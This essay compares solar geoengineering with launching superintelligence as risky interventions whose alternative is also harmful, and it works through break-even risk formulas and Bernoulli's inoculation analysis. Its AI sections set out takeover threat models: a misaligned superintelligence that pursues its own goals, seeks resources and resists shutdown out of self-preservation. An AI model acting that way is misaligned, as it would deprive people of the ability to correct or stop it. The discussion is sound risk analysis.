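# Deciding on risky large-scale interventions when doing nothing is also catastrophic

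## The decision problem and its two main cases

Governments, companies and international bodies may have to decide whether to take large-scale actions that could prevent a catastrophe but could also cause one. How much risk they should accept depends heavily on what will happen if they don't act. Someone who declines a game of Russian roulette is unharmed, so even a small chance of being shot is reason enough not to play. A risky operation might kill a patient with fatal heart disease this week, but without it the disease will kill them later.

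The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, drew this contrast to criticise writers who liken developing very advanced AI to Russian roulette. He describes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who can expect to live several more months without treatment. The risk of a fatal heart attack on any given day is small, but it rises slowly and accumulates. Bypass surgery concentrates the risk into a single day, and a patient who survives it gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they value later years relative to the next few months, how much better life would be after a cure, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

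The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, replaces the surgery analogy with that of a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, because waiting does almost no harm. Häggström grants that a new AI model may do far more good than five minutes saved, but holds that the possible harm still exceeds the intended benefit by many orders of magnitude. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be to refuse, since Bostrom's patient is dying and Häggström's passengers are healthy.

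Researchers who study deliberate cooling of the climate also use medical language. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2024) compare such cooling to treatments with harmful side effects and ask whether it could do more damage than the warming it would treat. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, accepts in *Solar radiation modification* that policymakers may one day deem such cooling "the less bad of two bad options", but warns that nobody can yet quantify the two sets of risks well.

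### The terms of the decision

An *intervention* is a deliberate large-scale action that could prevent a catastrophe or cause one. The *no-intervention path* is what would happen without it, including what everyone else would then do. The world still changes on this path. Greenhouse gases accumulate, people age, and a rival may build the AI system that one company decided not to build.

The *background hazard* is the yearly probability of the bad outcome on the no-intervention path. The *launch risk* is the one-off probability that the intervention itself causes the catastrophe. (Binder, in a 2021 timing model that Bostrom cites, calls the two "state" and "transition" risk.) To use invented figures, a background hazard of 1% a year adds up to a chance of about 40% over 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 63% over a century, while a launch risk of 10% stays at 10%. The cumulative background risk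 reaches that same 10% after about ten and a half years. This accumulation counts in favour of acting only to the extent that a successful intervention lowers the background hazard.

Both terms are simplifications. Bostrom concedes that advanced AI may have no single moment of launch, only a long series of advances and deployments, but he argues that the problem keeps the same structure. But Häggström points out that risks add up over a series. If developers accepted a separate 2% risk of extinction for each new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases. The climate case fits awkwardly because much of the harm from warming builds gradually, so a yearly probability means little until someone specifies the outcome, such as the collapse of a particular ice sheet.

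### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification, means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight. The most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would put reflective particles into the stratosphere, the dry, stable layer of the atmosphere above most clouds.

Volcanoes provide the main real-world evidence. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw 14 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where the gas formed microscopic droplets of sulphuric acid and water. The droplets reflected around 1% of incoming sunlight for roughly a year, and global temperature fell by around 0.5°C in the year after the eruption, according to SRM360's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, an introduction for general readers. The European Space Agency's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* puts the cooling at 0.3 to 0.5°C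 over the two years that followed.

A deployment would imitate the eruption continuously, with aircraft releasing sulphur dioxide, or some other material, about 20 km up in the tropics or subtropics. Winds would spread the resulting particles around the globe and then towards the poles. Global temperature could begin to fall within months (Lazard 2026, *Planetary Power*). SRM360 estimates that offsetting 1°C of warming would take roughly 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, close to what Pinatubo released, although published estimates differ by more than a factor of two. Most aircraft cannot reach 20 km. Engineers consider a purpose-built fleet feasible, but the Royal Society cites estimates that the equipment and infrastructure could take a decade or more to develop.

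The particles do not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would go on acidifying. They fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while the warming effect of carbon dioxide declines over thousands of years, so operators would have to replenish the layer continually. If emissions stayed above net zero, operators would also have to inject more over time to hold the same temperature. Nobody could know at the start how long the programme would have to last. The Royal Society warns that even "peak-shaving", in which the particles only hold temperature down while mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) catches up, might run for more than 100 years. A sudden stop during that time could cause rapid warming, known as a termination shock.

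As of December 2026, the world has not decided whether to use sunlight reflection technology (Kushnir 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*), but interest is growing. In October, more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik (Heatmap News 2026, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*), only a few years after hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. A start-up called Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither. Gruener (2026) says in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that nobody yet knows whether anyone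 could ever use aerosol injection responsibly, and lists 45 research activities meant to make an answer possible.

### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Capability and alignment are separate, so a system could be very capable but poorly aligned.

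People have high hopes for AI because much of medicine and science is cognitive work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. Bostrom expects more from superintelligence, including therapies that reverse ageing, regrown neurons for people with Alzheimer's disease, and help in avoiding wars and countering new biological weapons.

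The case for a risk of extinction starts from the same capabilities. Häggström argues that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, because evolution is unlikely to have produced the highest possible intelligence and thinking does not seem to need a biological brain. He adds that such a machine may arrive fairly soon, though he considers this much more open to debate. Unless its makers succeed at alignment, it may develop goals very different from theirs and put those goals ahead of human welfare.

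Two theoretical claims support the last step. The orthogonality thesis holds that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people. Häggström also cites existing AI systems, which sometimes behave in badly misaligned ways despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. He thinks the lack of a robot body would offer little protection, since an AI could act over the internet or persuade people to act for it. The argument makes catastrophe a serious possibility but does not by itself establish how probable it is.

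Some developers accept both parts of this view. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei compares humanity to a young civilisation that must avoid destroying itself with its own technology. Superintelligence does not exist yet, but in June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. He added that one or two more years of the current trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By September he was calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

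### How far the two cases resemble each other

Häggström calls geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to deploying superhumanly capable AI, because either could have enormous effects on virtually everyone on the planet. He makes the remark while discussing consent, but the two choices also have a similar structure. *Would solar radiation modification increase or decrease overall risk?*, by Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, compares the climate risks of a future without aerosol injection with the remaining and newly created risks of a future with it, an approach known as risk-risk analysis. Bostrom describes the AI decision in nearly the same way, as a choice "between different risky trajectories". In both cases, a few actors could impose the result on everybody else. Aerosol injection might be fairly cheap once the infrastructure existed, and Felgenhauer and colleagues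 think that its governance may have to restrain hasty action by a single country.

The two cases have different defaults, though. Nobody is cooling the planet with aerosols at scale, and someone would have to decide to start. Companies are already working towards superintelligence, so the decision there would be to stop.

Reversibility is the difference that matters most for how cautiously to begin. A government could start with a thin layer of particles and phase it out gradually if the results were bad. According to the Royal Society, the climate would return close to its unmodified state one to two decades after a halt. This safeguard is limited because confidently detecting the effect on surface temperature might take decades, depending on the scale of the deployment, so a government could be able to stop without knowing whether it should. Tang and Kemp add that in extreme cases it is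 unclear whether ecosystems would recover once the particles had gone. A misaligned superintelligence would be far harder to undo. Under the convergence thesis, self-preservation would be among its likely goals, so it might resist being switched off. Most of the precautions therefore have to come before launch, since extinction would rule out a second attempt.

Scientists also understand the physics of aerosol injection much better than anyone understands the behaviour of a future superintelligence. There is robust evidence that a globally coordinated deployment would lower average temperature, but its regional effects are less certain. Climate models disagree in some places about whether rainfall would rise or fall, according to Lazard, and the Royal Society considers the effects of the method less well understood than those of greenhouse gases. AI has no equivalent of the Pinatubo eruption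 to study, and Häggström says that no reliable estimates of the probability of catastrophe exist. He finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them examined the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, but they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The first test went ahead in July 1945 anyway. The physicists had a theory that let them calculate the reaction they feared, but there is no comparable theory of a superintelligence's goals.

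Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of "cosmic dice", in which the danger is a fixed number. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold back when something looks wrong. He is right that the risk of a launch always depends on how it is done. This is also true of aerosol injection, since a single party injecting particles in one hemisphere could cause large, unwanted changes in distant regions, which a coordinated programme might avoid. But once people have chosen how to launch, the risk still has some size, and a decision-maker still has to ask whether it is small enough.

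Finally, the two interventions differ greatly in what they could achieve. At best, aerosol injection would reduce heat damage, leaving too much carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and a programme to maintain. Advocates of superintelligence hope it would remove causes of death that people have always lived with. Bostrom puts the present toll at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is a little under 0.8% of everyone alive. A larger potential benefit can justify a larger risk, and by his calculations, launching superintelligence can be justified even at very high risk.

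The surgery comparison is weaker here, however, because ordinary mortality kills each person but leaves humanity in existence, whereas a failed launch could end humanity too. People alive today resemble the dying patient, but humanity as a whole may not. That depends on how severe its other threats are, and on whether the decision-maker counts only people who already exist (the person-affecting standard, which Bostrom adopts) or also the generations who could come later (the impersonal standard).

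### What a decision-maker has to answer

Anyone deciding on an intervention of this kind has to work through the following questions, and the later answers lean on the earlier ones.

1. What will happen without the intervention, once the likely actions of others are part of the picture?
2. What is the break-even risk, the launch risk at which acting and refusing have equal expected value?
3. For solar geoengineering, how do the dangers of a cooled world compare with those of a warmer one?
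4. For advanced AI, how does the launch risk compare with ordinary mortality and other threats to humanity?
5. Is it better to act now, to wait for a safer method, or to prepare without committing?
6. How should one choose under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes?
7. Does preparing the intervention make the alternative worse, for instance by weakening the effort to cut emissions?
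8. If every alternative is worse, does that make a harmful act permissible?
9. Who may take such a risk for billions of people who cannot each give or refuse consent?

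## Describing what happens without the intervention

Two people can agree on every fact about an intervention and still disagree about whether to carry it out, because they expect different things to happen without it. Suppose an intervention has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise removes the background hazard entirely. If avoiding the catastrophe is all that counts, someone who thinks it has a 5% chance of happening without the intervention should refuse, and someone who thinks the chance is 20% should go ahead. Much of the argument over solar geoengineering comes from this kind of disagreement. In *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, the philosopher Clark observes that research into aerosol injection looks like a feasible way to limit damage if the shift away from fossil fuels will come too late, but like a diversion of time and money if a rapid and fairly just shift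 is still politically possible.

### Three different claims

People who say that doing nothing is catastrophic may mean that individuals will die or suffer, that humanity or civilisation may end, or that someone else will carry out the intervention anyway. These claims need different evidence and justify different amounts of risk.

Bostrom begins his paper by playing on the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Yudkowsky and Soares mean that AI would kill all people and leave no descendants, whereas Bostrom means that everyone now alive will eventually die, mostly of disease and old age, while new generations take their place. Because births still outnumber deaths worldwide, the yearly death rate of just under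 0.8% is not part of the background risk of extinction. Treating it as such would imply that humanity has a better than even chance of dying out within a century.

Bostrom calculates only what existing people stand to gain or lose. He also says that a world without superintelligence already faces some existential risk, which seems likely to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Figures on ageing cannot support that claim, because it concerns humanity as a whole. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let him disown a reckless recommendation as the result of only one perspective. Whatever Bostrom's motives, readers who care about later generations, as Häggström does, need a further calculation before they can adopt Bostrom's results.

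People discussing the climate confuse the claim that climate change is disastrous with the claim that it endangers civilisation. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe last summer among recent climate impacts. Deaths on that scale are a disaster, but they do not show that civilisation is in danger. Arguments that civilisation is in danger usually rely on tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or in a way that is hard to reverse. Duncan McLaren, who studies the politics of geoengineering, warns in Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* that it remains hugely uncertain whether geoengineering could prevent the climate from passing them. If it could not, the danger from tipping points would be the same with or without geoengineering, so it would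 not be a reason to intervene.

The claim that someone else will act anyway is a prediction, and a small change in its probability can reverse the decision. Suppose a developer's launch would carry a 10% risk, a less careful rival's launch would carry a 15% risk, going first would stop the rival, and there are no other hazards. Refusing to launch raises the risk from 10% to 15% if the rival is certain to launch, but lowers it to 7.5% if the rival has only an even chance of launching. Going first reduces the overall risk only if the rival's chance of launching is above two in three. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling, because rivals who expect each other to launch may launch for that reason.

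A government might inject aerosols for reasons that have little to do with climate damage. McLaren suggests in his Legal Planet article that a state could mask just enough warming to justify continued use of fossil fuels for geopolitical reasons, or could seek an advantage over other countries. For a country deciding whether to join a careful joint programme, what happens without the programme may therefore include careless aerosol injection by another state.

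### Where present policies lead

Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, projected in November 2026 that current policies would lead to 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C. The UN Environment Programme's latest annual report projects 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their newest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The programme also calls a temporary breach of 1.5°C, the Paris Agreement's more ambitious goal, "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

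Projected warming depends on how many of their climate commitments governments are assumed to keep. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.6°C of warming if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets, and 1.9°C if they keep every promise they have announced.

Their record makes the upper end of that gap more likely. Climate Action Tracker finds that overall progress has essentially stalled for five years, and that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are undoing earlier policies. Clean sources did meet all of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, and the group thinks global emissions could be close to a peak. But emissions are still rising, and the lowest path it still considers achievable, in which warming peaks at about 1.7°C in the 2040s, would require them to fall by around 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in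 the early 2030s and 9% a year from 2035 to 2050.

About 2.7°C of warming is therefore a fair central estimate without the intervention, and 1.9°C is an optimistic one. Anyone who argues for geoengineering by assuming 4 or 5°C of warming this century has to explain why policies would become much weaker, or why the climate would respond more strongly than the projections allow.

### Testing assumptions about conduct

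Clark proposes testing whether an argument's assumptions about people's future behaviour are accurate and consistent. They are accurate if they roughly match what political actors are likely to do, and consistent if they don't expect good behaviour at one step and bad behaviour at the next without a reason. She applies these tests to the debate over whether to fund aerosol research on a scale that would make deployment possible, and finds that both supporters and critics often fail them.

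Some supporters assume full compliance, meaning that from now on everyone does what morality requires to bring about the energy transition. David Keith, a leading advocate of solar geoengineering research, has argued that the research would be worthwhile even if the world eliminated its emissions by 2050, because heatwaves, storms and rising seas would still harm people, especially the poor. Others add that cooling the planet would allow a slower, gentler transition, with more time to retrain coal workers and redesign power grids. Clark thinks that such arguments help to define a goal and to identify who is to blame for missing it. They cannot settle what to do now, because the assumption is inaccurate and a policy that would be right if everyone behaved well may be wrong if they do not, as when a technology developed to protect poor people from heat could help rich people to keep emitting.

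Other supporters assume partial compliance, meaning that some actors will keep failing to do their part. Joshua Horton and Keith made the best-known case of this kind in 2016. They expected emission cuts to fall short and the global poor to suffer most. They argued that well-researched aerosol injection could relieve much of that harm, so serious research had to begin soon.

The philosopher Marion Hourdequin objected that rich countries could already help the poor by cutting their own emissions faster or by paying for adaptation. If they care too little to do either, she asked, how likely are they to develop geoengineering with the poor in mind? Clark reads this as a charge of inconsistency and thinks that Horton and Keith can answer it. They claimed only that countries pursuing their own interests might also benefit the poor, not that rich countries would put the poor first. This is believable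 because a selfish government could refuse to pay for the energy transition, which will cost trillions, and still pay for aerosol injection, which would cost $2 billion to $10 billion a year according to estimates Clark cites.

Clark then raises a stronger objection based on the same assumption. If rich countries act only for their own benefit, they will have less reason to cut emissions once the particles are holding temperatures down. Horton and Keith's argument seems to assume that countries are selfish enough to make geoengineering necessary but responsible enough to keep decarbonising afterwards.

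Critics of solar geoengineering have a similar problem. In 2022 more than 60 scientists and other academics called for an international agreement not to use it. They said the current world order was unfit to control the technology fairly and effectively, yet they also held that the world could decarbonise if it took the right steps. Clark asks why institutions too weak to govern geoengineering should be able to manage decarbonisation. The critics might reply that the technology would make governments behave worse. Clark finds this plausible but unproven, since cooling could also free up money for cutting emissions.

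The critics could also argue, much as Clark allows Horton and Keith to, that the same motives can produce different behaviour when the trade-offs differ. Cheap renewable power gives even a selfish government some reason to cut emissions, but such a government has little reason to share control of the world's temperature. However, this defence covers only cuts that pay for themselves, which probably fall well short of 9% a year.

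Assuming that some people will behave badly is also too vague, because the right response depends on what they will do. Clark imagines ten people who need a dam to hold back a flood, five of whom will not help. If those five sit and drink coffee, the others should work harder and finish the dam. If the five steal materials at night and tear down what the others build, the others may do better to prepare separately for the flood.

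Clark herself proposes assuming that the most influential politicians, companies and interest groups will keep doing whatever they believe serves them. She prefers this to the usual assumption that nations act in the interests of their citizens, because leaders are often corrupt and a state may have no single interest. She also cites research by Martin Gilens and others, who found that policies with broad public support tend to fail if the economic elite opposes them. On her assumption, fossil fuel companies would slow the transition even if there were a moratorium on research, and there would be no way to reduce the harm quickly. If research continued, the same interests would use it to delay the transition further, and any deployment would favour rich countries, but later decision-makers might be able to relieve some of the damage. Clark does not say which of these futures is better, and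 she admits that good governance could change both. But she does show that critics must prove both that geoengineering would slow emission cuts and that the slower cuts would do more harm than the cooling could undo.

She also warns that not everyone may reason in this way. The head of a fossil fuel company cannot excuse a decision by assuming that the heads of fossil fuel companies will behave badly, because that person's own choices help make the assumption true. Similarly, someone who runs an AI company may be right that competitors will build superintelligence regardless, but cannot use that prediction to excuse their own company.

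### The options that a two-way comparison leaves out

A description of what happens without the intervention can be accurate about what everyone will do and still leave out something they could do instead. In *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering*, McLaren (2023) objects to analysts who present a choice between solar geoengineering and "unmitigated climate change". Countries will probably cut their emissions substantially, even if not by enough. Even the 2.7°C projection includes the effect of existing climate policies.

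McLaren proposes comparing only the climate risks that geoengineering could reduce, which exclude ocean acidification, for example, with all the risks that developing and using it would add, including the effects of any resulting fall in mitigation. An analyst should then consider other ways to reduce the same climate risks, such as stronger adaptation, local cooling, removing carbon dioxide from the air, or accepting a temporary overshoot of 1.5°C. McLaren hopes that some of these will prove "risk-superior", reducing climate, political and military risks together without trading one for another. A similar objection applies to Bostrom's simplest model, which compares only launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and so leaves out narrower AI for medicine.

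One reply is that an alternative counts only if someone might actually carry it out. In a 2023 report, the White House science office allowed for this by asking analysts to compare geoengineering with "plausible trajectories of ongoing climate change". Writing in Legal Planet, McLaren welcomed the wording but complained that the report never specified the trajectories.

Clark's accuracy test can help specify them. Local cooling and adaptation pass fairly easily where a city or country can pay for them, because it can act alone and keeps most of the benefit. Many poor countries could not pay, so they would depend on foreign money that may never arrive. A worldwide agreement to shrink rich economies, which McLaren also mentions, would need cooperation from actors who have resisted much smaller sacrifices. Even if such an agreement is a good idea, a forecast should not include it without explaining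 how it would come about.

Supporters of geoengineering have to meet the same standard. McLaren points out that their scenarios almost always involve well-governed deployment, often with a single global decision-maker, while mitigation fails as it does in reality. He criticizes a 2022 risk-risk analysis by Felgenhauer and colleagues for this, because it looked for ways to make geoengineering safer but treated the climate risks within each scenario as fixed. He would compare the worst plausible results of weak mitigation, such as crossing tipping points, with those of geoengineering, such as termination shock. A century of cooperative deployment is a hopeful scenario, so the fair comparison is with the hopeful projection of 1.9°C.

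### Harm depends on the comparison world

Saying that an intervention harmed someone means comparing their situation with another one. Suppose farming region A received 100 units of rain before global warming. Warming alone would reduce this to 80, but with geoengineering the region receives 90. It is 10 units worse off than before warming and 10 units better off than without geoengineering. Region B is dry and benefits from warming, which raises its rainfall from 100 to 120 until geoengineering returns it to 100. Region C loses rain to warming and then loses more to geoengineering.

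| Region | Before warming | With warming only | With geoengineering | Change from before warming | Change from the no-intervention path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 90 | −10 | +10 |
| B | 100 | 120 | 100 | 0 | −20 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 60 | −40 | −20 |

Harm that remains after an intervention isn't always the fault of those who intervened. The people of Region A have a real grievance about the missing 10 units, but it is against those who emitted the greenhouse gases, since those who deployed the aerosols made things better.

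Bunzl (2011), in *Geoengineering Harms and Compensation*, imagines farmers in Canada and Uganda. Warming raises the Canadians' harvests and cuts the Ugandans'. Geoengineering then causes both groups equal losses. Bunzl thinks tort law, which covers losses that one party causes another, would probably treat the two claims alike, but he argues that only the Ugandans morally deserve compensation.

To support this, Bunzl imagines a vaccine that makes a few people ill and slightly weakens the unusually strong natural immunity of a few others, to the level everyone else has. Most people would compensate those who fell ill but not those who lost an advantage. The example works because the advantage is small. When a referee asked about a loss of 10 IQ points among people with an IQ above 150, Bunzl conceded that this might call for compensation.

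Bunzl's second example is a neighbour who cuts down a tree, giving the house next door a view of the sea, and later plants another tree. Together, the two acts leave the house no worse off. But the people who cool the planet may not be the ones who warmed it, and people have a stronger complaint about losing a benefit the longer they have had it. Someone who has enjoyed the view for a week has little to complain about, but someone who paid for it when buying the house has more. Bunzl therefore recommends warning people early that gains from warming may not last.

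Svoboda and Irvine, in *Ethical and Technical Challenges in Compensating for Harm*, are less confident that anyone can determine who deserves what compensation. They consider restoring people either to the well-being they had just before deployment or to the well-being they would have had without it. If region A's rainfall had already fallen to 95 when deployment began, it lost 5 units by the first measure and gained 10 by the second. Their own example is a poor country that suffers a drought because of geoengineering but would have suffered even more from sea-level rise without it. The country could claim a large sum by the first measure and perhaps nothing by the second.

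Neither measure is satisfactory. Under the first, people in rich countries could be compensated for a slight loss, even though their own emissions would have hurt them more without geoengineering. The second requires deciding which emissions path the world would have followed. Suppose that region A would receive 80 units of rain at 2.7°C of warming but 92 at 1.9°C. If it receives 90 under geoengineering, that is 10 more than at 2.7°C but 2 less than at 1.9°C, so its right to compensation depends on whether governments would have kept their emissions promises. Svoboda and Irvine regard any such prediction as conjecture. A compensation fund would at least have to choose the path before deployment, since afterwards claimants and payers would each prefer the one that suited them.

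It is also hard to tell whether geoengineering caused a particular drought, because droughts would happen without it too. Svoboda and Irvine suggest estimating the fraction of attributable risk, which is 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, where *p*₀ is the probability of an event without the suspected cause and *p*₁ is its probability with it. Greenhouse gases doubled the probability of a European summer as hot as that of 2003, which gives a fraction of 50%. If geoengineering raised a region's yearly chance of severe drought from 5% to 8%, the fraction would be 37.5%. In that case *p*₀ would have to come from simulations of a world without geoengineering, so this method also depends on the no-intervention path.

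Svoboda and Irvine find no easy rule for who should pay compensation. Charging those who deploy the aerosols could bankrupt a poor island state that joined the programme to survive, while charging those who benefit or can afford it could penalise a country that had opposed deployment from the start. Money also cannot make up for some losses, such as a death or the end of a culture.

### Checking someone else's account

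The following questions can expose a weak account of the no-intervention path.

1. Does the author predict individual deaths, the end of humanity or civilisation, or action by somebody else, and does the evidence support that particular claim?
2. Would the intervention reduce the danger that the author describes, or does the danger exist on both paths?
3. What period does the forecast cover, and how wide is its range?
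4. Whose behaviour does the forecast depend on, and what have they done so far?
5. Does the author assume the same motives on both paths, and explain any change in behaviour?
6. Does the author, or the intended reader, control any of the conduct that the account treats as fixed?
7. If others may act anyway, how likely is that, and how much more dangerous would their attempt be?
8. Which other options are missing, and who would have the means and motive to carry them out in time?
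9. Does the author compare a well-run intervention with a badly run alternative, or the reverse?
10. When the author says that the intervention harms or benefits someone, what is the comparison world?

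## Calculating how much risk an intervention may carry

After describing the no-intervention path, a decision-maker works out how large a launch risk would be worth taking. A short formula is enough when only one kind of harm is at stake. Interventions that change many risks at once need a longer method based on the same reasoning.

### The break-even formula

Let L₀ be the value of the outcome without the intervention, L₁ its value if the intervention succeeds, and D its value if the intervention fails. The unit can be years of life, lives or money, provided that all three use the same one. If the launch risk is p, intervening has an expected value of (1 − p)L₁ + pD, and refusing has a value of L₀. Intervening is therefore better when

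(1 − p)L₁ + pD > L₀,

which rearranges to

p < (L₁ − L₀) / (L₁ − D).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. It divides what success would add by the whole distance between success and failure.

Suppose a patient can expect 10 more years of life without an operation and 25 if it succeeds, but will die at once if it fails. The break-even risk of failure is 15/25, or 60%. For a healthier patient who can expect 22 years without the operation, it is only 3/25, or 12%. If a failed operation would leave the first patient with 5 years instead of none, the break-even risk rises from 60% to 75%. If the first patient instead considers failure worse than death and rates it at minus 5 years, the break-even risk falls from 60% to 50%.

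L₁ has to be an average over every outcome other than the catastrophe, including disappointing ones. If a patient who survives the operation has a 40% chance of being no better off, L₁ drops from 25 years to 19 and the break-even risk from 60% to 47%. A very large L₁ pushes the break-even risk towards 100%, which is how Bostrom arrives at about 97% for superintelligence. If the launch risk is below the break-even risk, acting now is better than never acting, but acting later might be better still.

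### Bernoulli's case for inoculation

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated a break-even risk for inoculation in 1760, when smallpox caused about one death in thirteen. Inoculators put material from a smallpox sore into a healthy person's skin. This usually caused a mild infection and lifelong immunity, but sometimes it killed. Bernoulli's memoir appears in English in Bernoulli and Blower's *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (2004), with a commentary by the biomathematician Sally Blower, who considers the memoir the first known mathematical analysis used to try to influence public health policy.

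Bernoulli had no good records of how many people caught smallpox at each age, so he assumed that each year it infected one in eight of those who had not yet had it and killed one in eight of those it infected. He applied these rates to the astronomer Edmond Halley's survival table for the city of Breslau, starting from 1,300 births. About 17 babies died of smallpox in their first year, so without the disease 1,017 would have reached their first birthday instead of 1,000. He then assumed that other diseases would kill the same proportion of this larger group as before, and repeated the calculation for each later age. By age 25, there were 644 survivors instead of 565.

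Over the whole generation, this came to 34,605 years of life with smallpox, an average of 26 years 7 months, and 38,706 without it, an average of 29 years 9 months. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, entered Bernoulli's estimates into a modern formula and got 29 years 8 months for the average without smallpox.

If inoculation at birth either kills a child at once or protects it completely, D is zero and the break-even risk is (38,706 − 34,605)/38,706, or 10.6%. Bernoulli expressed this as 100 deaths in 943. He explained that the threshold is lower than 12.5%, the death rate among people who caught smallpox, because people who die of smallpox have already lived for some time and so lose fewer years than a baby killed by inoculation.

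The actual risk of inoculation was well below Bernoulli's break-even of 10.6%, but people disagreed about its size. Bernoulli thought 1 death in 200 would be "the very worst case", and a risk that high would have shortened the average life by less than two months. English records showed a higher risk. *Mortality data, risk probability, and the psychology of assent* (Spadafora, 2021) describes how the physician James Jurin collected reports from around the country in the 1720s. By 1726 he had counted 14 deaths among 724 people after inoculation, about 2%, and 2,957 deaths among 18,089 people with smallpox, about 16%. Even a 2% risk is less than a fifth of the break-even.

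Isaac Massey, a London apothecary who opposed inoculation, disputed the death rate Jurin used for natural smallpox. Inoculators turned away people in poor health, and the sick poor could rarely have paid them, so Jurin was comparing healthy, well-nursed patients with everyone who caught smallpox. Massey estimated that smallpox killed only about 1 in 42 of the comparable people who caught it. Bernoulli's model gives a break-even risk of roughly 2% if that rate replaces 1 in 8, which would mean that the inoculations Jurin recorded did about as much harm as good.

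Massey probably overstated his case. He later supported his estimate with a death rate of about 1 in 40 among people aged 5 to 18, but Dietz and Heesterbeek note that smallpox was least deadly at around 15, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk for infants. He was still right that both death rates have to come from similar people. He and Jurin never disputed the formula, but changing one input was enough to eliminate the case for inoculation.

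### D'Alembert's objection

The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that a risk of death weighs more heavily the sooner it comes. He thought that every patient would consider this, but that calculations like Bernoulli's left it out. In *On the Duration of Life*, he supposes that inoculation carries a 1 in 300 risk of death. The patient runs that risk within a month and stakes all the years they could otherwise expect, in return for a few extra years at the end of life, when they may be infirm.

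To show this, he imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live for 100 more years. Players would live 50 more years on average, longer than people of any age could then expect, but he thought nobody would want to play. Under the break-even formula, someone who would otherwise live another 40 years should play, because the break-even risk is (100 − 40)/100, or 60%, and the lottery's risk is only 50%. But that person may reasonably care more about the next 40 years than about the 60 after them. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its remaining length, the break-even risk would be 37% and refusing would be the right choice.

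The objection is much weaker against inoculation. Suppose someone can expect to live 30 more years and would gain another 3 from inoculation. A 1 in 300 chance of losing the 30 years is an average loss of a tenth of a year. This person would refuse only if a year lost now mattered about thirty times as much to them as a year gained later. D'Alembert did not say how large the adjustment should be, and he admitted that any rule for it would depend on vague hypotheses.

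*Les hasards de la variole* (Rohrbasser, 2011) treats d'Alembert as an exemplary sceptic about applying probability to decisions over human life. But he still did calculations, and Dietz and Heesterbeek credit him with a method for removing one cause of death from a survival table, which works for more diseases than Bernoulli's method does. His objection shows that a break-even risk is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how much each year of life is worth and to whom.

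He and Bernoulli were also advising different people. A government that inoculates 100,000 children can expect something close to the average result. A patient gets only one outcome, and so would a world that launched superintelligence. In such cases, we can't justify relying on expected value by saying that the results will even out.

### How far ahead to look

The break-even risk calculated from Bernoulli's table also depends on the age at which survivors are counted. It is 1.7% at age 1, 6.1% at age 5 and 12.3% at age 25. At the 2% risk that Jurin recorded, inoculation at birth would look slightly harmful after one year and clearly beneficial after five, because deaths from inoculation come immediately, while the smallpox deaths it prevents would have occurred over many years.

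A background hazard has the same effect. Suppose a disease has a 1% chance of killing a patient each year, and a cure would cut this to 0.2% but has a launch risk of 10%. The patient's chance of surviving T years is 0.99ᵀ without the cure and 0.9 × 0.998ᵀ with it. The break-even risk is 1 − (0.99/0.998)ᵀ.

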